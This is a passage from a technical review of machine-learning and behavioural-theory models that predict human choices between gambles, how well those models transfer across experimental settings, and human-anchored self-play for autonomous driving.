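In the first problem, three of the four tendencies favour the certain 3. In the second, both gambles can end with nothing, so pessimism no longer favours the 3, and the overall preference shifts towards the 4. The small number of imagined plays also explains why people neglect rare events after feedback, since three unbiased plays miss a 5% event 86% of the time. BEAST assumes that feedback makes unbiased sampling more common, so this neglect increases with experience.

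People differ in how many plays they imagine, how noisy their choices are and how strongly they lean towards the biased tendencies. To get a choice probability, researchers simulate a population that varies in these ways. One implementation, in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, simulates 4,000 people. Six numbers set the range of variation, and Erev and colleagues estimated them from 90 problems, each with five successive choice rates.

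### Forecasting choices before anyone makes them

A model with six adjustable numbers that accounts for fourteen anomalies could easily fit old results and still predict new ones badly. Erev and colleagues therefore published BEAST with their data in January 2015, invited other researchers to submit better models, and withheld the results of a new experiment until the deadline had passed. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations* later presented this competition as a remedy for a field that had relied on variants of prospect theory for decades.

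The organisers received 25 models, and the 12 best were all variants of BEAST. The three variants of prospect theory did worse, as did the seven entries that relied mainly on statistical methods such as machine learning. The ranking is weaker evidence for BEAST than it seems, because BEAST was public and more than half of the entrants built on it.

The errors below are mean squared errors multiplied by 100, as is often done in this field. An error of 1 means predictions typically miss the observed choice rate by about 10 percentage points. BEAST had an error of 0.99 in the new experiment. The winning variant, which Cohen and Cohen describe in *DC44*, had an error of 0.88, compared with 0.58 on the problems used to develop it. Even a model with strong assumptions and few adjustable numbers did noticeably worse on new problems of the same kind.

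### Turning a theory into a starting point

Several standard machine learning methods did far worse than BEAST on these data when given only the raw features of each problem, such as its payoffs and probabilities. Their errors ranged from 5.5 to 7.4, which means typical misses of 23 to 27 percentage points. Ninety problems were too few for these methods to learn how people choose.

Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, had a network learn the theory before it learned from people. Their method has three steps:

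1. Generate about 100,000 new problems by computer and label each one with BEAST's predicted choice rates. This requires no new human data.
2. Train a neural network to reproduce those predictions. The network receives 12 numbers describing the problem and outputs the share of people who will choose gamble A.
3. Fine-tune the network on real human choices at a learning rate of 0.000001, a thousandth of the rate for ordinary training. Each update changes the network very slightly, so it keeps most of what it learned from BEAST unless the human data repeatedly contradict it.

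Bourgin and colleagues call the result a cognitive model prior. It resembles Yang and colleagues' optimal start, but it already includes human errors. All the network's weights can change, so training can correct a mistaken assumption, which it could not do for the theory-of-mind learner in the driving simulations.

| Model | Error in the 2015 competition | Error in the 2018 competition |
|---|---|---|
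| Standard methods, raw features | 5.5–7.4 | – |
| BEAST (revised for 2018) | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Competition winner | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Best earlier hybrid | 0.70 | – |
| Network pre-trained on BEAST, then fine-tuned | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The earlier hybrid fed BEAST's components and prediction into a machine-learning algorithm. The 2018 winner, also an entry by Bourgin and colleagues, used similar inputs with gradient boosting, which builds a series of decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. Its developers later called it BEAST-GB. Both approaches require calculating BEAST's output for every new problem, whereas the pre-trained network needs only the raw description.

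These gains come with two reservations. BEAST's 0.99 came from a forecast made before the results were public, but Bourgin and colleagues developed their method after the test answers were available. They warn that researchers gradually tune their methods to published test sets. The sets are also small. When they repeatedly drew samples of 210 problems, the size of the 2018 training set, BEAST's error varied widely between samples.

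### The learning curve on choices13k

To get a more reliable test, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices13k, a dataset of 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems. Each online worker answered 20 problems, several times each, for 75 cents plus a bonus that depended on their winnings. On average, 16 people answered each problem.

They set aside 20% of the problems for testing. They then trained one network from random weights and another from the BEAST prior on between 1% and 100% of the remaining 10,400 or so problems, and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

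| Share of training set | Problems | Answers, at 16 per problem | How much lower the error was with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 104 | 1,700 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 2,600 | 42,000 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 5,200 | 83,000 | 0.03 |
| 75% | 7,800 | 125,000 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 166,000 | 0.002 |

At the start of the curve, with an amount of data that about 80 workers could have supplied, the prior cut the error from 3.9 to 1.6. With the full training set, the error was 0.947 without the prior and 0.945 with it. Although BEAST is wrong about many problems, the BEAST prior did no visible harm at any point, unlike the mistaken Beta(8,2) prior described earlier. Pre-trained networks also needed fewer passes through the data.

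With 4% of the training set, about 416 problems and 6,700 answers, the pre-trained network's error fell to 1.38. A random forest, the best of the other types of algorithm that Bourgin and colleagues tried, still had an error of 1.41 with the whole training set. Part of that difference comes from the network itself, which eventually did much better than the random forest even without the prior. Bourgin and colleagues compare the 1.38 with an error of 2.0, which is probably that of the network trained on the same 416 problems without the prior. If so, the network predicted more accurately when it had the prior and 104 problems than when it had 416 problems and no prior.

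Sampling noise is probably why the error was still 0.95 after 10,400 problems, when it was 0.53 in the 2015 competition with far fewer. In Erev and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation of individual choice rates was about 0.4 for many problems. If the online workers varied as much, averaging 16 of them would leave a squared error of 0.4² / 16 = 0.01, or 1.0 on this scale, that no model could remove. With 125 people per problem, as in the first of those experiments, it would be 0.13. The noise is lower for easy problems, where nearly everyone makes the same choice, but it probably accounts for most of the 0.95. It adds equally to the errors of both networks, so it does not affect the differences in the table. But the 0.09 at a quarter of the training set may be a substantial part of the error that a better model could remove.

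The prior had an advantage here because the problems in choices13k came from the same computer-generated set that Bourgin and colleagues had used for pre-training. The network had already been trained on the test problems with BEAST's predictions, though not with people's answers. A developer who can't anticipate the range of future problems would have a less suitable prior.

BEAST also depends on human data that the learning curve leaves out. Erev and colleagues fitted it to about 214,000 choices by fewer than 300 students. Those choices covered only 90 problems, and the theory extended what they showed to thousands of others. A developer who wants predictions about gambles doesn't need to collect this data again, but for a task that nobody has studied, someone would have to collect the data and then develop the theory.

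### How much data a flexible model needs to overtake the theories

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) compared networks with different amounts of built-in theory on 9,831 problems. The most constrained network calculated expected utility but learned the shape of the utility function from the data. Another used prospect theory and learned both the value function and the weighting function. The least constrained received all the numbers describing the two gambles and could combine them in any way.

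After training on a quarter of the data, or more than 2,000 problems, the learned utility function predicted choices better than every utility formula earlier researchers had proposed. For prospect theory, learned functions overtook the classic formulas with a fifth of the data, a little under 2,000 problems. The most influential earlier experiments had only a few dozen problems, and even the largest had fewer than 300. At that scale, theories devised by people generally predicted better than networks, and BEAST predicted best. With about 9,000 training problems, the unconstrained network was well ahead of BEAST. The network therefore overtakes BEAST somewhere between a few hundred and 9,000 problems.

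Having this much data also changed the ranking of the theories. Cumulative prospect theory, the standard modern version, beat the original prospect theory when data were scarce, but the original did better when data were plentiful. None of 21 other well-known theories outperformed prospect theory on the full dataset.

| Network | Problems where it favours the same option as most people |
|---|---|
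| Expected utility, learned utility function | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, learned value and weighting functions | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained | 84.8% |

The unconstrained network predicts better largely because it can capture how people's view of one gamble depends on the other, whereas expected utility and prospect theory value each gamble separately. Peterson and colleagues built on this finding with the mixture of theories, a model that switches between two utility functions and between two weighting functions depending on the pair of gambles. If one gamble is better than the other in every outcome, the model predicts a fixed rate of mistakes. By mean squared error, it generalised as well as the unconstrained network and needed less data.

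As with the theory-of-mind learner, the error of the more rigid networks levels off too early, because they cannot represent how one gamble affects the other. The mixture of theories is constrained in a way that closely fits how people choose, and it keeps most of the reduction in data needed without its error levelling off at a high level. But Peterson and colleagues needed thousands of problems, and an unconstrained network for comparison, to identify that constraint.

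Later studies tried other ways to combine theory with flexibility. Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky, in *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model*, rewrote BEAST so that its parameters can be trained like a network's. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes an automated search for short formulas that fit choices13k. The search rediscovered expected utility and prospect theory, and one of its formulas predicted the option most people chose in 82.4% of problems, about the same as the prospect theory network. In this domain, a short formula can therefore be as accurate as a network with the same kind of constraint, though the search used people's choices in almost 9,000 problems.

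### A prior from arithmetic

Bourgin and colleagues left open how good a theory has to be to make a useful prior. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, tried a starting point with no psychological theory. They trained a small language model, with about 10 million parameters, on a million computer-generated calculations of the kind needed to work out expected values, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. In one version of the training data, each probability and amount of money appeared about as often as it does in everyday life, while in another all values within the range were equally common.

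They then froze the model, gave it the calculation for each gamble, and recorded its internal activity as lists of numbers. They used logistic regression to predict people's choices from these lists. The table gives the share of variance explained on choices13k, excluding trials with feedback.

| Basis of the prediction | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic model before any training | 21.0% |
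| Difference in expected value | 31.6% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% |
| Arithmetic model trained on sums with corrupted answers | 57.5–61.4% |
| Arithmetic model trained on correct sums | 69.3–70.8% |
| Network trained directly on human choices | 82.7% |

The higher figure in each range is for the version with everyday frequencies. Zhu and colleagues emphasise these frequencies, but using them adds only 1.5 percentage points when the sums are correct. Most of the benefit comes from practice with numbers, and a surprising amount of it remains even when the answers to the sums are wrong.

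The arithmetic model was trained without human choices, but the regression was fitted to them. The regression took three lists of 320 numbers each as input, so it had up to 960 weights to fit, compared with a handful for prospect theory. The 70.8% is therefore the accuracy of a prior combined with thousands of answered problems, and the comparison doesn't show how few problems would have been enough. The untrained model's low score makes it unlikely that the regression accounts for most of the accuracy.

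The arithmetic model did apply to more kinds of choice than prospect theory, which makes no predictions about delays. With a new regression, it predicted choices between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. On one dataset of such choices it explained 67.8% of the variance, compared with 53.4% for hyperbolic discounting, the standard theory. In hyperbolic discounting, a payment x delayed by time t is worth x / (1 + kt).

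Zhu and colleagues also tested Llama 3, a general language model with 70 billion parameters. When they described the gambles in words and asked it to choose, its probabilities explained 14.2% of the variance. A regression on its internal activity explained 66.2%. The model had evidently learned something relevant to human choice that its answers did not reflect, and the researchers needed human data to extract it. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on pooled data from many psychology experiments, uses human data for the same purpose on a larger scale.

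### Choices that are not numerical gambles

BEAST needs payoffs and probabilities, which everyday choices rarely provide. In the experiment reported in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025), people chose between verbal descriptions. One option might sound consistent but unlikely to bring a surprisingly high reward, while the other would suit someone who enjoys risk. The researchers tried several ways of adding BEAST to their models, including pre-training on 20,000 numerical problems labelled with its predictions, but models without behavioural theory predicted the choices better. BEAST therefore gave no advantage with verbal descriptions, although using it as a prior had replaced hundreds of answered problems with numerical gambles.

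In games of strategy, each player's payoff also depends on what the other does, so a theory has to specify how people reason about each other. Using an approach similar to that of Peterson and colleagues, *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* trained a network on people's decisions in simple games, then modified it to make it interpretable. How well people responded to their opponents and reasoned about them depended heavily on how complicated the game was. More data therefore could not correct a theory that assumes a fixed depth of reasoning, much as it could not correct one that values each gamble separately.

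A prior also helps less as a model gets more data about a single person. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes models of individual preferences in moral dilemmas and films, fitted to up to 19 of a participant's 20 choices and tested on the rest. A model that also used the participant's feedback predicted much better at first than one that learned only from their choices, but the gap closed as choices accumulated. Each choice between two options carries little information, so even a rough statement of what someone cares about can replace several choices.

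The best prior for gambles is in dispute. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) calls BEAST the leading predictive model for the kinds of problems used in the competitions. But *Beyond analytic bounds* (Agassi and Plonsky, 2024) discusses another large dataset, on which prospect theory came first among 58 models. Datasets differ in how researchers chose the problems and recruited the participants, and a network trained on one dataset can learn its peculiarities along with general facts about human choice.

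## Tests that train on one group of experiments and predict another

Researchers usually test a model of human behaviour on data set aside from the same experiment that supplied its training data. Bourgin and colleagues did this with choices13k, a large online dataset of choices between gambles. The same computer program generated the training and test gambles, and the same kind of online worker answered both for the same pay. A model can do well on such a test partly by learning facts that may not hold in other experiments, such as how often participants clicked without reading. Its error on the test gambles therefore doesn't show how much worse it would do in a new experiment.

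Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, notes that economists often need predictions for places where they have no data. A development economist, for example, might need to forecast how many people in one Indian village will take out a small loan, using records from other villages. Liang and four other economists developed a way to test how well models make such predictions. They collect data from many settings, train a model on data from one, measure its error in another, and repeat for every pair.

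### Transfer error and two ratios

Let e(A → B) be the error in setting B of a model trained on data from setting A. The economists use three measures:

- Transfer error is e(A → B) itself.
- Normalised transfer error is e(A → B) divided by the lowest e(B → B) that any model in the comparison achieves.
- Transfer deterioration is e(A → B) divided by the same model's own e(B → B).

Suppose a model trained on answers from Peru predicts how people in Poland value lotteries, with a typical error of $6. Trained on the Polish answers instead, the same model would have an error of $5 and the best competing model an error of $4. The transfer error is then $6, the normalised transfer error is 1.5 (6/4) and the transfer deterioration is 1.2 (6/5).

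Transfer error is in dollars, so an average over many settings depends heavily on those with large prizes. The normalised version corrects for this and for some groups of people being harder to predict than others. Transfer deterioration estimates how much collecting data in the new setting would reduce a model's error. In the example, training on Polish answers would cut the error by a sixth. A model with a low deterioration can still predict badly, since one that is equally bad everywhere has a deterioration of about 1. Both ratios compare an error on new data with an error on data the model was fitted to, so they somewhat exaggerate what retraining would achieve.

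### A forecast interval for the next setting

With 44 settings, there are 44 × 43 = 1,892 ways to choose one for training and another for testing. The economists calculate the error for every pair and take the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile as a forecast for a setting nobody has observed yet. If n is the number of settings, r the number used for training each time and τ the upper percentile, the new error falls within the range with a probability of at least

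2 × τ × (n − r) / (n + 1) − 1

Here that is 2 × 0.95 × 43/45 − 1 = 0.816, which the economists round down to 81%.

The fraction 43/45 accounts for the pairs of settings the economists haven't observed. Adding the new setting to the other 44 would give 45 × 44 = 1,980 pairs, of which they have observed 1,892, or 43/45. The formula assumes the worst case, in which every unobserved pair has an error outside the range. It does not depend on the number of people or answers in each setting. Even the range from the smallest to the largest of the 1,892 errors has a guarantee of only 91%. By the same formula, a 95% guarantee would take 79 settings.

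The guarantee assumes that the settings, including the new one, are independent draws from one population. This assumption fails if researchers tend to run experiments where they expect strong results. The economists also derive a weaker guarantee for a new setting from a somewhat different population. If every kind of setting is between half and twice as common in that population as in the original, the error stays below a higher limit with a probability of at least 85%, compared with 91% under the original assumption. Neither guarantee covers a policy unlike anything tried before, unless the analyst has records from before and after similar changes elsewhere.

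### Forty-four groups of people valuing lotteries

The economists applied these measures to certainty equivalents, the guaranteed amounts that people consider as good as a lottery, such as $4 for a 50% chance of $10. They gathered about 121,000 of these valuations from 14 papers in experimental economics. Twelve papers supplied one group of participants each, another supplied two, and a study of risk preferences around the world supplied 30, one per country. The 44 groups had between 72 and 8,906 valuations each. All the lotteries had two possible prizes.

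The comparison included expected utility theory with one adjustable number and prospect theory with up to four. The black-box models were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees that sort lotteries by yes-or-no questions, and a kernel regression, which gives the most weight to the training lotteries most similar to the new one.

When the economists trained and tested within a single pool, each black-box method beat both theories in 38 of the 44 pools, but the margins were small. Averaged over the pools, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times. The ranking changed when they trained in one pool and tested in another.

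| Model | Transfer error, in dollars | Normalised transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.6–16.4 | 1.04–2.14 | 1.00–1.30 |
| Prospect theory, four adjustable numbers | 2.5–16.0 | 1.02–2.62 | 1.00–1.82 |
| Random forest | 2.7–31.4 | 1.02–6.42 | 1.02–6.42 |
| Kernel regression | 2.8–33.6 | 1.02–5.33 | 1.01–5.29 |

Each range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The lower ends are almost the same, so the choice of model hardly matters when a transfer goes well, but the upper ends are far apart. The random forest was more accurate than prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs, though rarely by much. In the worst pair, its error was nearly 33 times as large as prospect theory's.

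The last column helps show when new data are worth collecting. At the 95th percentile, the random forest's error was more than six times what it would have been with training in the new pool, compared with 1.3 times for expected utility. The upper end of expected utility's normalised error was also lower than prospect theory's, although expected utility predicted less well within pools. Prospect theory's extra parameters helped it fit the pool that supplied the data, but they made some of its bad transfers worse.

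### New lotteries and new people

Pools can differ in their people, who may be more cautious, or in their lotteries. The pools from the 30 countries differ mainly in their people, because participants in 29 of the countries valued the same 27 lotteries and participants in the other valued 23 of those. When the economists repeated the analysis with only these countries, the ranges of transfer error for the theories and the black boxes were indistinguishable. The theories and black boxes still differed on the two ratios, but much less than before.

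A simplified version of the economists' own example shows why. Suppose people in the training pool value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. Expected utility theory fits this exactly if the utility of x dollars is x^0.576, and a decision tree fits it by predicting $3 for every lottery. If people in the next pool value the same lottery at $4, both models are wrong by $1. Suppose instead that the next pool faces a lottery that pays $20 with 10% probability and $10 otherwise, and values it at $11. The theory predicts $10.87, while the tree still predicts $3, which is less than the smallest possible prize.

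The economists then tried to predict how much worse the random forest would do than prospect theory in each pair, using only descriptions of the lotteries, not how people valued them. Describing the training lotteries cut the squared error of this prediction by about 60%, while describing only the test lotteries hardly helped. The most informative single feature was whether the size of the larger prize varied in the training pool. When the models were trained on one of the three pools where it did not vary, the random forest's error was on average 5.47 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.43 times for the other pools.

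In 129 of the 1,892 pairs (6.8%), the model was trained on one of those three pools. Those pairs alone are enough to determine the 95th percentile, so the random forest's 6.42 may mostly reflect training data in which the prizes never changed. Prospect theory still has a modest advantage when the training data are more varied.

In this study, theory therefore replaced data about new lotteries but not data about new people. Neither kind of model can predict that participants in the next country will be more cautious without data from them. The earlier test with simulated drivers changed the situations as well as the person, because a driver who reacts differently takes both cars into positions missing from the training data. The fact that the theory-of-mind learner also did better with new drivers therefore does not necessarily contradict the lottery result.

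### More answers or more settings

More answers from the training pool reduce the error in other pools only up to a point. With a million more valuations of the same 27 lotteries, a random forest could estimate the average valuation of each one very accurately, but it would have no better basis for predicting how people value a lottery with much larger prizes.

Observing more pools while still training in one gives the developer a more reliable forecast of how large the model's error will be, but doesn't make the model more accurate. Pools from the same paper may resemble each other, so the economists also counted each of the 14 papers as one setting. The guarantee for the same percentiles then fell from 81% to 65%, though the black boxes still transferred worse.

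Training the random forest on three pools instead of one considerably narrowed its range of errors, though the theories kept their advantage. Pooled data cover more kinds of lottery, so the forest has to extrapolate less. How many pools it needs depends on how varied each one is. If every pool contained a single lottery drawn at random, a black-box model would need about as many pools as it would otherwise need lotteries.

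### Why online data mispredict laboratory choices

*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024) similarly tested models trained on choices13k. If people choose between gambles in much the same way everywhere, a model trained on thousands of problems should easily predict a smaller dataset. The researchers trained several models on either choices13k or the laboratory data from the 2015 prediction competition, then tested each model on both datasets. The table gives mean squared errors multiplied by 100, as in the previous section.

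| Model and training data | Laboratory test problems | choices13k test problems |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST, fitted to laboratory data | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Random forest, laboratory data | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| Network pre-trained on BEAST, then laboratory data | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Random forest, choices13k | 1.44 | 1.03 |
| Network pre-trained on BEAST, then choices13k | 1.38 | 1.00 |

The figures can be compared fairly only within a column, because fewer people answered each problem in choices13k, and the resulting sampling noise raises every figure on the right. On the laboratory problems, the network fine-tuned on choices13k had 2.6 times the error of the same network fine-tuned on 90 laboratory problems, even though choices13k is far larger. On the choices13k problems, the network fine-tuned on laboratory problems had 2.8 times the error of the one trained on choices13k.

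The researchers looked for the cause by checking which gambles the two networks disagreed about. A description of the gambles, with their payoffs and probabilities, explained 12% of the variation in the disagreement. Adding features that psychologists consider important raised this to 58%. The networks differed most when one gamble was clearly better, and the network trained on choices13k gave predictions closer to 50%.

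The clearest cases involve stochastic dominance, in which one gamble is at least as likely as the other to pay any given amount or more. In the paper's example, gamble A has a 90% chance of paying $96, a 5% chance of paying $14 and a 5% chance of paying $12. Gamble B has an 85% chance of paying $96, a 5% chance of paying $90 and a 10% chance of paying $12. Nobody who prefers more money has a reason to choose B. In nearly all such problems, people in the laboratory chose the better gamble 84% to 100% of the time. In choices13k, the range was 62% to 97%.

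This pattern suggested that some of the online workers were guessing. Bourgin and colleagues had excluded people who chose the gamble on the same side of the screen more than 80% of the time, but that rule misses anyone who clicks at random. The researchers therefore added two numbers to the laboratory network. One is the share of people who guess, and the other shrinks the log-odds of everyone else's choices towards zero, which makes them less consistent. The best fit had 27.6% of people guessing and multiplied the log-odds by 0.62. Where the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose a gamble, the adjusted model predicts

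0.724 × 86% + 0.276 × 50% = 76%

The adjustment changes a prediction of 60% to 55%. It reduced the laboratory network's error on the choices13k test problems from 2.77 to 1.53, closing more than half of the gap to the networks trained on choices13k. It also raised the network's error on the laboratory problems from 0.53 to 1.43.

The evidence that workers guessed is indirect, since nobody observed their attention, and noise doesn't explain the whole gap. But the result suggests that developers could adapt a model with little new data, because estimating two numbers that describe how careful people are takes far fewer answers than training a new network. The researchers, however, used the large dataset to estimate those numbers. Whether to include the guessing depends on whose behaviour a developer wants to predict, since it makes a model more accurate for hurried online workers and less accurate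 for people who are paying attention.

The same tests also show how much a prior helps. Bourgin and colleagues found that pre-training on BEAST no longer helped once a network had the whole of choices13k. The new tests gave the same result for a second type of network, whose error was 1.34 with the prior and 1.33 without it. On the laboratory problems, however, the prior lowered that network's error from 2.01 to 1.83. A learning curve from a single experiment can therefore understate how much a prior helps in other experiments. Some of the benefit here may have come indirectly from laboratory data, because BEAST's parameters were estimated from laboratory choices.

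### How many people a transferred model replaces

A developer who needs predictions in a new setting can also ask a few people there. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of the 2018 prediction competition using each model's equivalent number of observations. This is the number of people whose average choice in a problem would predict the next person's choice as well as the model does. Halving a model's squared error roughly doubles this number.

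The competitors trained their models on 210 problems from earlier experiments and predicted a new experiment with 60 more. The winning model, which combined BEAST with machine learning, was worth data from 23.7 people per problem. The best entry without machine learning, a variant of BEAST, was worth 22.7, and the difference was not significant. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th out of 20 and was worth 15.2. In a later comparison on problems without feedback, BEAST was worth 15.2 people and the better of two versions of prospect theory was worth 7.2.

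These numbers are small if the developer has one new decision to predict, since asking 24 people costs little. They matter more when there are thousands of possible situations, or when nobody can ask people in advance. The test was also fairly easy, because the organisers chose the new problems from the same range as the old ones.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) reports later, harder tests of the winning model, now called BEAST-GB. The model generalised well to experimental contexts it had not been trained on. It did better there than "direct empirical generalization", which appears to mean using people's choices in one context to forecast those in another. If so, a model built on theory can predict behaviour in a new experiment better than people's actual behaviour in an old one can, perhaps because the model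 averages out the old experiment's noise.

The choice of problems also helps explain the dispute over whether BEAST or prospect theory is the better model. Prospect theory does best on problems that researchers constructed systematically by hand. BEAST does at least as well on randomly selected problems with new people. A ranking of theories on one kind of problem set may not hold for the other.

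### Completeness and restrictiveness

A theory can fit one experiment well because it is right or because it could have fitted almost anything. Liang describes two measures that help distinguish these cases. Completeness is the share of the possible improvement over a naive guess that the theory achieves. Restrictiveness measures how much the theory rules out. To calculate restrictiveness, researchers generate random patterns of behaviour, fit the theory to each one as closely as possible, and divide its average error by that of a simple baseline, such as a constant prediction. A score of 0 means that the theory can reproduce any pattern, and a score of 1 means that it fits random patterns no better than the baseline.

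Prospect theory scores only 0.28 for lotteries with two prizes, which means it could have closely fit many other patterns too. Its 95% completeness in predicting how people value these lotteries is therefore weaker support than it seems. The theory rules out more when lotteries have more possible prizes, so a good fit there would be better evidence.

The low score also makes it unlikely that the black boxes in the 44-pool study transferred badly just because they were too flexible. Prospect theory is also flexible on two-prize lotteries, yet it transferred much better. Its advantage is that the few numbers it learns from one set of lotteries also determine its predictions for every other lottery, while a random forest can learn about one region of prizes without changing its predictions elsewhere. Liang treats portability, or performance across settings, as a separate property because neither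 completeness nor restrictiveness captures this difference.

### Other kinds of decision

Few researchers have run such tests outside the study of gambles. Liang cites one on conditional cash transfers, which pay poor families on conditions such as their children attending school. In that test, models built on economic theory gave better policy recommendations for new places than black-box methods, in line with the results on gambles.

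The level-1 model of play in strategic games assumes that each player expects the opponent to choose at random and picks the best reply. It predicted play in existing laboratory games very well. Liang and a co-author suspected that those games had something in common, so they trained an algorithm to recognise games in which the model would fail and had people play new games of that kind. The model predicted people's choices in these games poorly, though the choices still followed consistent patterns. In separate work on games that the model had mispredicted, they found that players were avoiding risk. A version of the model with risk aversion predicted the existing data as well as black-box algorithms did, and it also predicted play well in other games.

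Another remedy is to train on a wider range of tasks. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 computer-generated games, and their network predicted these decisions better than the leading theories did. Covering so many games reduces the need to extrapolate to new ones, but it doesn't protect against the problem found in choices13k, where all the participants may share a habit that people elsewhere lack.

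Changing only the presentation of a task can also make a model's predictions much less accurate, at least when the decision-makers are language models. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote several versions of seven standard economic decision problems, with identical payoffs but different descriptions. They fitted a simple behavioural model to a language model's choices in some versions and used it to predict the choices in another. Its predictions were substantially worse than those of a model trained directly on that version. The study didn't test people, who may be less sensitive to wording. But a researcher who uses a language model to simulate participants can't assume that, because its choices match people's under one wording, they will also match under another.

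## Driving logs and online chess

The cooking-game recordings contain less than four hours of play, and choices13k contains about 240,000 answers. Driving companies have hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings, and chess websites have well over a hundred million games. Researchers can therefore train one model on a small part of the records and another on all of them, and measure how much the extra data improves predictions. Situations on the road and on the chessboard also rarely repeat exactly, so a model has to predict what people will do in situations it hasn't seen, though the task is usually familiar.

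### Anchoring self-play to human driving

A simulated car can learn to drive by self-play if it is rewarded for reaching its destination and penalized for colliding. But it may still drive on the wrong side of the road or speed through narrow gaps. Developers can add a reward term for each missing habit, and the earlier program GIGAFLOW needed nine separately tuned terms. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse and colleagues used human recordings instead and measured how many they needed.

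The recordings come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of nine-second traffic scenes from the robotaxi company Waymo. In each scene, an expert driver was manually driving the car that carried the sensors. The method has two stages:

1. Behaviour cloning on that driver's actions produces a human model, which Cornelisse and colleagues call the anchor. They trained four anchors, on 67, 200, 1,200 and 12,000 scenes, or about 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving.
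2. They freeze the anchor and train a second network from random weights by self-play, with copies of it controlling everyone in the scene. It earns 1 for reaching its destination and loses 1 for colliding or leaving the road, and a penalty keeps its behaviour close to the anchor's.

The loss that the second stage minimises is

L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ × average of KL(anchor ‖ policy)

θ is the set of the network's adjustable numbers, and L_PPO is the usual loss of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The average is over the situations the policy reaches while driving. λ, set to 0.075, weights the penalty, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary self-play.

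The KL divergence grows quickly as the policy's probability for an action that is likely under the anchor approaches zero. Suppose the anchor gives a 90% probability to waiting at a junction and 10% to going. A policy that waits half the time has a divergence of 0.37, one that waits 10% of the time has 1.76, and one that waits 1% of the time has 3.82. The policy therefore departs far from the anchor only where doing so earns enough reward, for example by avoiding a crash.

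A poor human model can still be useful as an anchor for self-play. When the anchors drove on their own, the 30-minute anchor reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of test scenes, and the 30-hour anchor in only 67%, because small errors compound when a cloned model drives. The policies trained by self-play with these anchors succeeded in about 97% of scenes, because the reward corrected the anchors' mistakes.

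The technique comes from Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players must cooperate with rivals. Programs trained by self-play developed conventions that worked well with copies of themselves but poorly with people. Researchers then penalised the programs for departing from a model of human play, both in training and when searching for a move. The piKL method, which Laidlaw and colleagues used in Minecraft, applies this penalty during search.

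Two groups had already tried the method in driving, but neither measured how much human data it needs. One group's simulator was slow and completed only 140 million time steps in five days. The other group used an anchor trained on all 500,000 scenes in the Waymo dataset. Cornelisse and colleagues could run 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one graphics card. That speed made it practical to repeat the training with different amounts of human data.

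### What 30 minutes of driving changed

In the main test, the policy controlled one car in each of 10,000 new scenes while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. Replayed drivers don't react to the policy's car and may hit it from behind, so the researchers separately counted "at-fault" collisions, in which the policy's car drove into something in front of it. They compared the policies with SMART, an imitation model that learns from recordings without self-play.

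| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached destination without either | SMART's at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% | – |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% | 25.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% | 12.5% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% | 6.9% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% | 3.3% |
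| 52 days | – | – | – | – | 1.6% |

Thirty minutes of driving data cut the model's at-fault collision rate by two thirds, to less than half that of SMART trained on 52 days of driving, or 2,500 times as much. That version of SMART also learned from the other road users in each scene, so it had about five times as much data as 52 days suggests. The model's at-fault rates with 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of data are within each other's margins of error, so its learning curve is flat after half an hour. SMART kept improving, but more slowly as its data grew. Tripling its data from 10 to 30 minutes halved its at-fault rate, while the last halving took about 40 times as much data.

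Compared with using no human data, 30 minutes of it reduced collisions but made the car leave the road more than twice as often, so the overall success rate rose by only 0.1 percentage points. Ten minutes of data raised total collisions from 2.7% to 3.9% and lowered the success rate by 2.6 points. The ten-minute anchor succeeded in only 24% of scenes, and the penalty probably pulled the policy towards the anchor's mistakes. A human model based on too little data can therefore be worse than no model, as the mistaken Beta(8,2) prior was.

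The advantage over SMART also depends on the scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues selected the 200 test scenes in which the car's path most often crossed those of other road users. In these scenes, the at-fault collision rate was 4.9% without human data, 2.6% with 30 minutes of it, and 2.7% for SMART with the full dataset. SMART reached its destination safely far less often (43%, compared with 93%), but it was no more likely to cause a collision.

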